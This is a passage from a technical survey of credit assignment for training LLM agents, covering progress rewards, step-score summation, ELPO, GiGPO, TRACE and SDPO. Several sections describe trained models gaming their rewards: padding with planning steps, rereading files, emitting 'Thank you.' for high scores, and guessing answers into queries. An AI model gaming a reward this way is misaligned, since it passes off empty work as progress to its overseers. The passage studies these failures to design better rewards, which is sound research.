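Part of the original ranking survives. Every passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one earns at most 0.25, so no single failure can outrank a success. Averages over many attempts are another matter, because an agent that fails well can make up for passing less often. Let agent 1 pass with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and agent 2 with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. The worst case is that all of agent 1's failures end almost complete and all of agent 2's end with nothing. Agent 1 then averages 1.25*p*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) and agent 2 averages 1.25*p*<sub>2</sub>.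 The reward can favour the less successful agent only if

$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{0.25\,(1-p_1)}{1.25} = 0.2\,(1-p_1)$$

Suppose agent 1 passes 10% of the time and its failures average 0.9 progress, while agent 2 passes 20% of the time and its failures average 0.1. Their average rewards are 0.33 and 0.27, so training would favor agent 1 even though it passes half as often.

A possible gap of up to 20 percentage points is large for tasks this hard. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved 3.2% of them with one attempt at each, and under the bound, the reward could rank a model with that pass rate above an agent that solves 22%. Such a reversal would require the two agents' failures to differ greatly in quality, and nothing suggests that it happened. Hu and colleagues argue that a reversal would show up as lower pass rates, and they do report pass rates. They used a weight of 0.25 in every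 run and did not try others.

### What the progress reward achieved

Hu and colleagues graded 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the warehouse task to see how often a success-only reward would leave nothing to learn from. Half the groups came from the untrained 27B model and half from the trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a success-only reward would have given every attempt in a group the same reward. When the reward included progress, it varied within all 24 groups.

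In one group of attempts, the trained model submitted an incomplete warehouse twice, ran out of context (the amount of text it can handle) five times, and once built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. Progress scores separate these cases well. They also show that the agents had trouble partly with finishing within their context limit, a problem the reward does not address directly.

The main comparison of rewards used Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 264 of the easier tasks. It was tested on 18 expert-written computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five attempts at each. The mean score gives partial credit.

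| Training reward | Mean score | Mean of best score in five tries | Share solved per try | Share solved within five tries | GPU hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| Success only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Success and changes in progress | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| The same, with one average for whole attempts | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
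| Success and current progress at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.7 |

The difference between 0.11 and 0.06 is two tasks solved instead of one, with a single training run of each kind. The rise in the mean score is based on more data, but that score includes partial credit, which training directly rewarded, and the share of attempts that fully solved a task barely changed. The evidence that the 9B agent completes more tasks is therefore weak. No version scored progress only at the end, so the comparison can't show whether grading every turn was worth the extra work.

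The saving in computation seems better supported. The trainer discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward and samples new ones until it has eight useful groups, so with a success-only reward it runs many attempts that it can't use. That probably explains most of the difference between 16.7 GPU hours per step with the success-only reward and 9.0 with the progress reward. By contrast, the sampled step rewards that Singh and colleagues tested made each update several times slower.

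The full method did more for a larger model. After training on all the tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved five test tasks within five tries, up from three. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 shorter command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 76.4% to 79.4%. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they combine the effects of the reward and the new tasks. At 9B, the tasks alone seem to have done little, since training on them with a reward only for success did not change the mean score.

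### How agents exploit step scores

The last row of the table above comes from a small change to the reward. Each turn was rewarded for the level of progress after it, rather than the change in progress, and was credited only with its own reward. An agent whose files score 0.9 then gets 0.9 for rereading one of them, and 0.9 again for rereading the next. Attempts grew longer, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted anything. The mean score didn't fall, but the number of solved tasks dropped from two to one. This is a mild version of the bicycle problem, since the agent earns reward by staying at a high level of progress when it should be finishing.

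Adding up step scores causes worse problems when the scores come from a learned model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used its scores to train mathematics models. They credited each step with the minimum of its own and later scores, instead of the usual sum. In the strict form of this method, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero.

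The paper's worked example is a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. Negative scores mark the incorrect steps. The middle columns come from the paper, without the baseline, and the last column applies the strict minimum.

| Step | Kind | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
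| 1 | planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Although the answer is wrong, summing the step scores makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The model learned to plan and never solve anything. The three planning steps alone would score 2.71, more than the full attempt's 2.54, and adding more planning steps would raise the total without limit. With the minimum score instead, a wrong solution makes no step more likely, and padding can't raise the score. In training, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the minimum that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores.

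Training on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25, even with an added reward for correct final answers. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum instead of the sum, training on step scores alone did about as well as training on final answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

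Using the minimum still lets very short answers score well, a problem reported in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. A model that stopped after the three planning steps would earn 0.75, compared with the −0.70 for going on to attempt the task. From about training step 270, every run that relied only on the step scores failed in this way. The models wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and the reward model gave these outputs high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model scoring each step without information about whether anything follows. Their benchmark results come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't include this decline.

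Combining step scores with rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3 with this combination, against 48.3 when trained on final answers alone. One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those 5 points, but the combination also scored higher with the two other models. But training still collapsed within five updates when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for one model, which began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted.

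Summing step rewards is not harmful in itself. Hu and colleagues also sum them, but each reward is a change in measured progress, so the total can't exceed 1 however many turns an agent takes. They also use a minimum, counting a checkpoint no more than its weakest prerequisite. Their scorer examines files, which show less completed work when an agent stops early.

### A small reward that takes over

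Rewarding only changes in a score does not make a step reward safe. Wang (2026) showed this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* with agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. At every step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and the score, Φ, was the accuracy of that prediction. The reward for changes in Φ could total at most 0.1 per attempt, compared with 10 for success. Yet whenever Wang kept this reward on under standard GRPO, training in this simulation collapsed, and the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

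The cause is the division by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt fails, the success term is the same for all of them. If the prediction reward supplies most of the remaining variation, its weight λ cancels:

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the unweighted prediction reward, *s̄* its average and *σ<sub>s</sub>* its standard deviation. A reward meant as a hint becomes the whole objective, and lowering its weight has no effect. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and in each case the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 and success ended at 1% or less. Telescoping didn't prevent this either, because the trainer normalised each step's reward separately and never used the sum.

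Removing the division stopped the collapse, but success only returned to the level of training without the reward. An agent can predict the next observation well without completing the task. The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover this design, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions, not only on the environment's state.

Hu and colleagues cite this result and say that their reward is safe in groups of failures only because Φ measures real progress. Another reason may be that their training recipe subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, the same change that prevented collapse in Wang's experiments. Nobody has tested their progress reward with the division restored, so it is unclear how much of the stability comes from the quality of the scorer.

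### How fine the steps should be

Even when progress can be measured, a designer has to choose how often to reward it and for how long. Some evidence comes from robotics. *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms on tasks made up of several subtasks, such as putting one object after another into a box. It compared a reward for success only, an added reward for each completed subtask, and a finer reward for progress within subtasks, as estimated by a small learned model.

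They also changed how much a failure affects the advantages of earlier actions. In PPO, the training method they started from, an action's advantage includes later surprises, meaning outcomes better or worse than a value network predicted, with smaller weights for more distant ones. If a robot completes two subtasks and fails the third, the failure lowers the advantages of the good actions before it. Their method gives surprises from a failed subtask less weight in the advantages of actions from earlier subtasks. The usual weights still apply within the failed subtask and between subtasks that succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent.

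| Reward | Plain PPO | With blame limited at subtask boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| Success and completed subtasks | 80.2 | 89.4 |
| Success and fine-grained progress | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| Success and fine-grained progress, faded out | – | 89.6 |

Finer rewards worked best with plain PPO, but with the new method the subtask reward did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that denser rewards are not always better. But the gap is only 0.4 points. If each figure comes from 500 trials, as in their main test, that is a difference of two trials, which could easily be due to chance. Limiting the blame made a far larger difference of 9.6 points when only success was rewarded.

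They fade out the fine-grained progress reward as training proceeds. The reward gives the robot something to learn from while it rarely succeeds, but once it succeeds often, the reward may dilute the signal from final success and draw the robot towards small local gains. Fading gave the highest figure in the table, though the margin was too small to confirm this explanation.

The same schedule would be risky on the tasks that Hu and colleagues built. When every attempt in a group fails, only measured progress distinguishes the attempts, so fading it out would again give them all the same reward. Tying the fade to each task's success rate would avoid that, and would also remove the incentive to score well on failed attempts once an agent can pass.

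## Finding the step that caused a failure

In the warehouse example, the progress reward did not identify the turn that overwrote a good table, and such a reward works only where a program can grade half-finished work. Some newer methods need only the final check or the known answer, and are meant to identify the step that ruined a failed attempt so that the update can penalise it without penalising the sound work before it.

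### Searching for the point of no return

*Learning from the Irrecoverable* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELPO (error-localised policy optimisation) for agents that solve problems with tools such as a code interpreter. ELPO looks for the first irrecoverable step of a failed attempt, the earliest step after which the current model can no longer reach a correct answer. The model can still recover from any mistakes before that step. In a preliminary test, the researchers changed one step in each failed attempt and let the model finish again. Correcting the first irrecoverable step led to a correct answer in many more attempts than correcting a random error.

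Restarting after every step would take a lot of computation, so ELPO uses binary search. It keeps the first half of the failed attempt, lets the model finish from there a few times and checks the answers. If any completion succeeds, the fatal step must come later. If none does, it must be in the first half. Suppose an attempt has 16 steps and step 11 is the fatal one:

| Restart after step | Completions that succeed | Steps that remain possible |
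|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 2 | 9–16 |
| 12 | 0 of 2 | 9–12 |
| 10 | 1 of 2 | 11–12 |
| 11 | 0 of 2 | 11 |

Four restart points are enough because each one halves the range of steps that could have caused the failure, so an attempt twice as long needs only one more. The search works because once an attempt can no longer succeed, it can't become recoverable at a later step. For example, if no continuation from step 8 can succeed, none from step 12 can either.

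That logic holds for true success rates but not for small samples, and ELPO runs only one to three completions at each restart point, with more where the model's word choices after a tool call are less certain. If the model would still succeed in 30% of completions, three in a row fail 34% of the time, and the search then wrongly moves to earlier steps. If every restart point is recoverable, the search still returns the last step, even if the attempt failed through bad luck. "Irrecoverable" therefore means that the current model did not recover in a few tries. Liang and colleagues note that the identified step can change with the model or the sampling budget.

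The search uses no more than the usual 16 runs per problem. ELPO collects three failed attempts and searches the one in which the model's uncertainty rose most after tool calls. It repeats this cycle until it reaches the limit, counting each completion as one run. In the example, four restart points would take 4 to 12 runs. The completions also serve as training data, whereas the trainer discarded the continuations that Singh and colleagues sampled after scoring them.

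### Turning the search into advantages

The failed attempt and its completions form a tree that branches at every restart point. A finished run is worth its reward, 1 or 0. A stretch of steps *s* that several runs share is worth the average of the branches that follow it:

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Child}(s)|} \sum_{c \,\in\, \mathrm{Child}(s)} r(c)$$

ELPO then computes two advantages for each stretch. The branch advantage, *A<sup>b</sup>*, compares its value with the alternatives from the same restart point. The trajectory advantage, *A<sup>t</sup>*, compares whole runs as GRPO does, and a shared stretch gets the average for all the runs that pass through it. Both subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. The final advantage is

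$$A = \lambda A^b + (1-\lambda) A^t$$

with λ = 0.5. The table applies this to the 16-step attempt, assuming that its tree of nine runs is the whole group.

| Steps of the failed attempt | Successes among runs sharing them | Branch advantage | Trajectory advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2 of 9 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 9–10 | 1 of 7 | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| 11 | 0 of 5 | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
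| 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.27 |
| 13–16 | 0 of 1 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.27 |

Ordinary GRPO would give all 16 steps −0.53. With ELPO, step 11, the fatal step, gets the largest penalty and the first eight steps get none. The successful completion that replaced step 11 gets +1.64, so the model also learns what it could have done instead. But steps 9 and 10 still get a small penalty, and so do steps 12 to 16, which could no longer change the result.

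ELPO also allows larger corrections to tokens from the fatal step onwards. Clipping normally takes effect once a token's probability has fallen to 80% of its old value, but ELPO lowers that limit to 68.5% for these tokens.

### How well the search works

Liang and colleagues tested ELPO on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 runs per problem for every method. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. DemyAgent is an earlier recipe for training agents that use tools.

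| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| DemyAgent | 59.4 | 43.2 | 30.5 |
| ELPO | 60.7 | 48.1 | 31.1 |
| ELPO without the search | – | 45.8 | 29.1 |
| ELPO without the tree advantages | – | 43.4 | 28.9 |
| ELPO without looser clipping | – | 47.2 | 29.8 |

DemyAgent is the fairest comparison because it used the same starting model, training data and basic recipe. ELPO leads it by 1.3 points, but more than half of that comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. With Qwen3-4B, the lead is 0.7 points (72.6 against 71.9). Removing the tree advantages lowered accuracy the most and left ELPO level with DemyAgent on AIME 2024. Finding the fatal step apparently helps little unless the update also uses the comparison between branches.

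The researchers checked the search by comparing the steps it picked in failed AIME 2024 attempts with those identified by separate tests of recoverability. ELPO found the right step in 66.8% of cases, compared with 47.4% for choosing the step where the model was least certain and 32.6% for choosing at random. Random choice can be right that often only if attempts typically have about three steps, which fits the roughly three tool calls that ELPO's agents settled at. At that length, binary search saves almost nothing over testing each step. It is mainly useful for attempts with dozens of steps, which these experiments did not test.

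One AIME 2025 problem shows the kind of mistake that ELPO is meant to correct. The task is to count the triples of integers with a certain property. The DemyAgent model wrote a program to try all 387 million combinations, got no output, and ran essentially the same program again. It then answered 123 without computing it. The ELPO model switched to a faster way of counting after its first program timed out, and reached the correct answer, 735.

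ELPO looks for a single fatal step, so it works poorly when several small errors together cause the failure. Like the Monte-Carlo reward, it needs some successes. On problems that the model almost never solves, the search tends towards the first step, whether or not that step caused the failure.

### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO, which appeared earlier as a remedy for careless steps in a grid game, gets a comparison between actions without restarting anything. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced it for tasks in which different attempts pass through the same situation, such as the same web page or the same room. After running an ordinary group of attempts, the trainer looks for these repeated states and groups the actions that agents took from each. *State2State* (2026) gives the resulting advantage as

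$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where *A<sup>E</sup>* is the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt, *A<sup>S</sup>* is the advantage within the repeated state, and ω is a weight. Suppose four attempts reach the same page. Two follow one link and later succeed, and two follow another and fail. Ignoring discounting, the returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give the first link +1 and the second −1. The trainer needs no extra runs for this, because it only regroups steps it already has.

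The method depends on a rule for deciding when two states are the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the rule requires identical text, a changed timestamp can prevent a match. If the rule is too loose, the trainer compares actions from situations that called for different decisions. If a state occurs only once, the trainer has nothing to compare it with.

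Zhang reports that GiGPO beat GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Results elsewhere are weaker. In Liang and colleagues' tests on seven benchmarks, GiGPO averaged 54.0 and GRPO 51.2, but nearly all of the difference came from one science benchmark, GPQA-Diamond. Both methods averaged about 54 on the other six. GiGPO did worse than GRPO on long web searches, as the next comparison shows. States probably repeat less often there, since agents phrase their queries differently and get different results.

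### Measuring whether the answer became easier to predict

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores the tool calls of agents that search for documents, without using restarts or repeated states. After every call, a frozen copy of the model from before training computes the probability of the known correct answer, given the transcript so far. A call earns credit if it raised that probability.

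This is not an estimate of how often the agent will succeed from that point, which is what sampled continuations measure. Let *ℓ<sub>k</sub>* be the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after *k* tool calls. The remaining gap is *d<sub>k</sub>* = −*ℓ<sub>k</sub>* + 0.1, and the credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap therefore scores log 2, or about 0.69, however large the gap is. The ratio matters because a small absolute change means little when the agent is far from the answer but a lot when it is close.

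A search that returns only links may not change the gap, even when it leads to the right page. Tao and colleagues therefore average the credit over the current call and the next two, with weights in the proportions 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In this invented example from the middle of an attempt, the gap starts at 4.0 and doesn't change for several turns after the last row.

| Action | Gap afterwards | Credit for this call alone | Credit with look-ahead |
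|---|---|---|---|
| searches and gets a list of links | 4.0 | 0 | +0.23 |
| opens a page with the key fact | 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.10 |
| repeats an earlier search | 2.0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| opens a misleading page | 4.0 | −0.69 | −0.28 |

The look-ahead rewards the useful search but also spreads the penalty for the misleading page to the two calls before it. A harmful call normally keeps negative credit, unlike the table overwrite in the warehouse example. But if the agent undid the harm on the next turn, the look-ahead would cancel 80% of the penalty.

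The trainer multiplies this credit by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary outcome advantage. The last few calls also get an extra share of the outcome. The trainer doesn't normalise the credits within each group, so their weight stays small even when every attempt fails, which avoids the collapse that Wang found.

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on invented search questions, with eight attempts per question and up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The table shows percent accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard searches in a fixed set of documents, and average accuracy over four search benchmarks.

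| Training | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

The smaller model's gain, from 7.2% to 35.6%, came mostly from the outcome reward. GRPO alone reached 30.0%, and credit for tool calls added 5.6 points. With the larger model, a different outcome-only method, GSPO, reached 39.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, only 2.9 points below TRACE. The controlled comparisons rest on single training runs, but TRACE beat GRPO on all four benchmarks with both models.

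Accuracy also depends on the settings. Rewarding the plain change in log-probability gave 32.4%, compared with 35.5% for the ratio. The longest look-ahead tested lowered accuracy to 28.9%, below GRPO, and giving the credit too much weight lowered it to 31.1%.

TRACE requires a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the same measure would work for a software patch across several files, where many different texts would be correct. The measure may also be exploitable because the transcript includes the agent's own messages. An agent that writes a correct guess into a search query could make the answer more predictable without finding any evidence for it.

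### When a step's effect can be known

Each of these methods estimates a step's effect differently, and none of the estimates is automatically the effect itself. Zhang defines the effect of an action *a* by comparing it with an alternative *a*′ from the same starting state:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid \text{same state before the action}\right]$$

Here *R*(*τ<sup>a</sup>*) is the final reward when the agent takes action *a*. How harmful a step looks depends on the alternative it is compared with, which model finishes the attempt and how the checker scores it. For example, a vague search query may seem harmful compared with a precise one but helpful compared with no search.

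Zhang first shows that restoring the state makes the effect measurable. If the trainer restores everything to how it was before the action, runs both actions, and finishes both attempts under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of Δ. Full restoration is difficult because it includes the model's internal state as well as the agent's files and processes, and the internal state may not come back exactly when the model rereads the old text. Zhang recommends restarting several times from what should be the same point to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

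Without a restored state, the record of an attempt may not even reveal whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an example of two worlds. A hidden coin flip decides which of two actions the agent takes, and the agent always succeeds. The text before the action is always the same. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had taken the other action:

| Hidden coin | Action taken | Result | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
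|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1 | success | fails | succeeds |
| tails | 0 | success | succeeds | fails |

In world 1, an agent that always took action 1 would succeed every time, and one that always took action 0 would succeed half the time, so the effect of choosing action 1 is +½. In world 2, the effect is −½. The records from both worlds are identical, so no method that uses only the text, the actions and the results can distinguish the two worlds, however many attempts are recorded.

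In the example, something outside the record influences both the action and the result. A language model normally samples its action at random given the text it has read, so this cannot happen if the record contains all of that text. The problem returns when a method compares actions using less information than the agent had.

GiGPO can do this when it matches states without matching histories. Suppose several agents reach the same product page in an online shop. Those that have already checked the size press "buy", while the others open the description first. Buying will look like the better action, although an agent that hasn't checked the size should read the description. Comparisons of recorded attempts are valid only if agents in states treated as the same have tried both actions, and their choice was unrelated to anything else that affects success. Zhang therefore treats GiGPO's results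 as support for its grouping method, not as proof of what each step caused.

ELPO comes closer to Zhang's standard because it reruns the attempt. Liang and colleagues tested it on code execution, calculation and closed questions, where restarting is fairly easy, but not on live websites, where a page may change before the restart. TRACE makes a prediction about the answer and never tries an alternative action. Zhang accepts that such predictions can be useful for training, provided nobody presents them as measured effects.

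Even a correctly measured effect doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake. Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from cases where the agent lacked information it needed, and from sensible exploration that found nothing. For example, querying a database that turned out to be empty may have been the best choice available.

### Telling an agent why it failed

An advantage can mark the faulty step but doesn't show what was wrong with it. Two robot studies from November 2026 tested how much an explanation helps. Neither study trained the language models it tested as agents. The agents read the feedback and changed what they did next, so the results show how useful the information was to them, not the effect of training on it.

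In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, the agent has to sort coloured cubes into two boxes, but a nearly invisible lid covers one of them. For eight of the harder tasks, they collected each model's failed first attempts, then gave a fresh copy of the model the record of one failure and a single retry. They varied what else they told it. Each row of the table adds to the information in the row above, and the figures are the percentage of retries that succeeded.

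| Feedback before the retry | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43.3 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| The size of the error | 53.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| The physical cause | 93.3 | 71.4 | 61.1 |
| A repair that works | 83.3 | 85.7 | 58.3 |

Every model succeeded more than twice as often when the feedback named the cause of the failure as when it reported only that the attempt had failed. The stronger models could evidently make the repair once they were given the cause. Sonnet 5.5 still failed in nearly 40% of retries, partly because it handled objects less reliably.

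The samples are small, with 15 failures for Opus 5.5, 14 for GPT-6 Astra and 18 for Sonnet 5.5, each retried twice. Naming the cause raised Opus 5.5's successes from 13 to 28 of 30 retries. When it also received a working repair, it succeeded three fewer times, a difference too small to show on its own that the extra help did harm. Xie and colleagues did find that agents given a repair tended to follow it mechanically and adjusted less when something changed.

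The task with the invisible lid shows how agents go wrong without this information. When Opus 5.5 knew only that its first attempt had failed, it noticed that the gripper stopped too early, concluded that a cube had touched the wall of the box, and used the retry to adjust the position. A copy that knew about the lid first lowered the empty gripper to feel for it, then pushed the lid off and placed the cubes. No model removed the lid in any of the 36 attempts in the main experiment. Agents also repeated mistakes that were easy to see. After a stack collapsed because one of the boxes was an empty carton, the stack collapsed again on the next attempt in 15 of 17 cases.

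Keeping a record of earlier attempts helped even when nobody named the cause of the failure. Opus 5.5 failed 57 first attempts. Within two more tries, it recovered 36 of them when it kept its full history and 14 when each try started without any memory. In the feedback experiment, the designers already knew the cause of each failure because they had planted the traps. In ordinary training, someone or something would have to diagnose each failure first.

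### How much detail helps

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of report for agents that write a program to control a robot, receive a report on how it performed, and revise the code. One gave only the result of each episode, another gave the outcome of every robot motion, and the third gave the outcome of every skill. A skill is a meaningful unit of the program, such as locating or grasping an object. Success rates are percentages, measured on arrangements of objects that the agent had not seen.

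| Report | Tool Hanging | Syringe Packing | Gear Meshing | USB-C Insertion | Cable Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Per episode | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Per motion | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Per skill | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 | 52 |

In Tool Hanging, the robot has to hang a wrench by its ring. It failed because the program misjudged the ring's position, but the miss came at the end of the task, so agents that saw only the final result kept rewriting the last movement. The report on skills included the values that each step returned, which exposed the bad estimate. The report on motions was finer-grained but left out perception, because locating an object involves no movement. Agents given this report did better than those given only the final result, since the error eventually showed up as a wrong motion, but they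 succeeded only half as often as those given the report on skills.

Syringe Packing had the opposite result, with the coarsest report doing best. When a syringe lies across the opening of its container, the problem is obvious from the final state. Success was 35 to 40 points lower with reports that gave more detail about the intermediate steps.

Agents' success depended on how a report expressed information as well as how finely it divided the task. Agents succeeded at Tool Hanging 15% of the time when reports gave outcomes without any positions, and 25% when reports gave object positions in the coordinates of the room. Giving the same positions relative to the objects raised this to 63%, although an agent could have calculated one from the other. Labelling the relevant parts, such as the ring, raised it to 90%. The skill-level report in the table above included these labels, so its 90% does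 not come from the choice of unit alone.

The models also differed in how well they used the same kind of feedback. In a separate comparison where every model also had a library of expert-written skills, Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting and Sonnet 5 both started at a 45% success rate. After two rounds of reports and revisions, Opus 5 reached 74% and Sonnet 5 reached 46%.

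## Turning error messages into training signals

In the robot studies, an explanation of a failure helped only while it was in the model's context. Training has to change the model's parameters so that the model avoids the mistake without the explanation. That requires converting the explanation into advantages, but GRPO uses only the score.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) obtained such advantages from the model itself. Its method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), computes each answer token's probability with and without the feedback, and trains on the difference.

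### Scoring the same answer twice

The model first writes several answers to a question, and a program runs them. For each answer, the trainer builds a longer prompt from the question and the feedback. The feedback can include an error message, a failing test, and a correct answer if another attempt in the same group found one. The trainer then appends the original answer to this prompt and computes the probability of each of its tokens. Hübotter and colleagues call the model the student when its prompt contains only the question, and the teacher when the prompt also contains the feedback. Distillation means training a student to match a teacher's probabilities, and here both are the same model. The loss is

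$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

where *x* is the question, *f* the feedback and *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> the part of the answer before token *t*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as the student favours tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the model ignore the feedback.

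Minimising this loss amounts to a policy-gradient update in which every candidate token *ŷ* has its own advantage:

$$A_t(\hat y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In an example from the paper, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The table shows invented probabilities for the token after `range(1, n`.

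| Candidate token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| plus sign (the one the model wrote) | 0.90 | 0.15 | −1.79 |
| closing bracket | 0.08 | 0.80 | +2.30 |
| anything else | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |

With SDPO, the plus sign gets an advantage of log(0.15/0.90), or −1.79. The closing bracket gets +2.30 although the model never wrote it, so the update also indicates what should replace the mistake. A token whose probability the feedback doesn't change gets zero. GRPO would penalise every token of the failed answer equally and would not indicate an alternative.

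The teacher only scores existing text, so the trainer doesn't need to sample a new answer. A model can score all the tokens of a finished answer in one parallel pass, but it has to generate them one at a time. Scoring therefore avoids the main computational burden of the sampled step rewards that Singh and colleagues tested. The trainer also saves memory by comparing only the 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position and lumping the rest together. Because an error message can change the teacher's probabilities, a group in which every attempt failed can still produce an update.

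### Keeping the teacher stable

Each update to the student also changes the teacher, since they share parameters. If the teacher starts to favour something wrong, the student learns it, which makes the next teacher worse. Hübotter and colleagues compared four teachers on programming problems:

| Teacher | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The current model | 36.1 |
| The model from before training | 48.8 |
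| A slow-moving average of the student's parameters | 49.3 |
| A mixture of the current and original teachers' predictions | 50.6 |

With the current model as teacher, training eventually diverged, and its best result was still below GRPO's 41.2%. The slow-moving average replaces 1% of the teacher's parameters with the student's at each update, so after 80 updates the original parameters would still have a weight of 45%. Most of the benefit came from preventing rapid change, since letting the teacher improve during training added at most 1.8 points over keeping it frozen, with standard errors of up to 0.9 points.

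### Where SDPO won and where it did not

The main test used Qwen3-8B and 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO reached 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO and 27.9% before training, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Both methods trained on the same problems used for the final score, and the tests that supplied the feedback were a random half of the tests used for scoring. The result therefore measures how fast a model learns a fixed set of problems, and SDPO had an advantage because its feedback included details of some of the scoring tests, while GRPO's included only passes or failures.

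SDPO changes both the information in the signal and its granularity. To separate the two effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which shows that the text helped even without finer-grained credit. Performance improved further with a separate advantage for each token, and was best with one for each candidate token.

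Error messages produced only part of the gain. After up to 60 training steps, the student reached 39.9% when its teacher was given only the program's output, 42.6% when the teacher was given only a correct answer from the same group, and 48.3% when the teacher was given both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stay close to that attempt.

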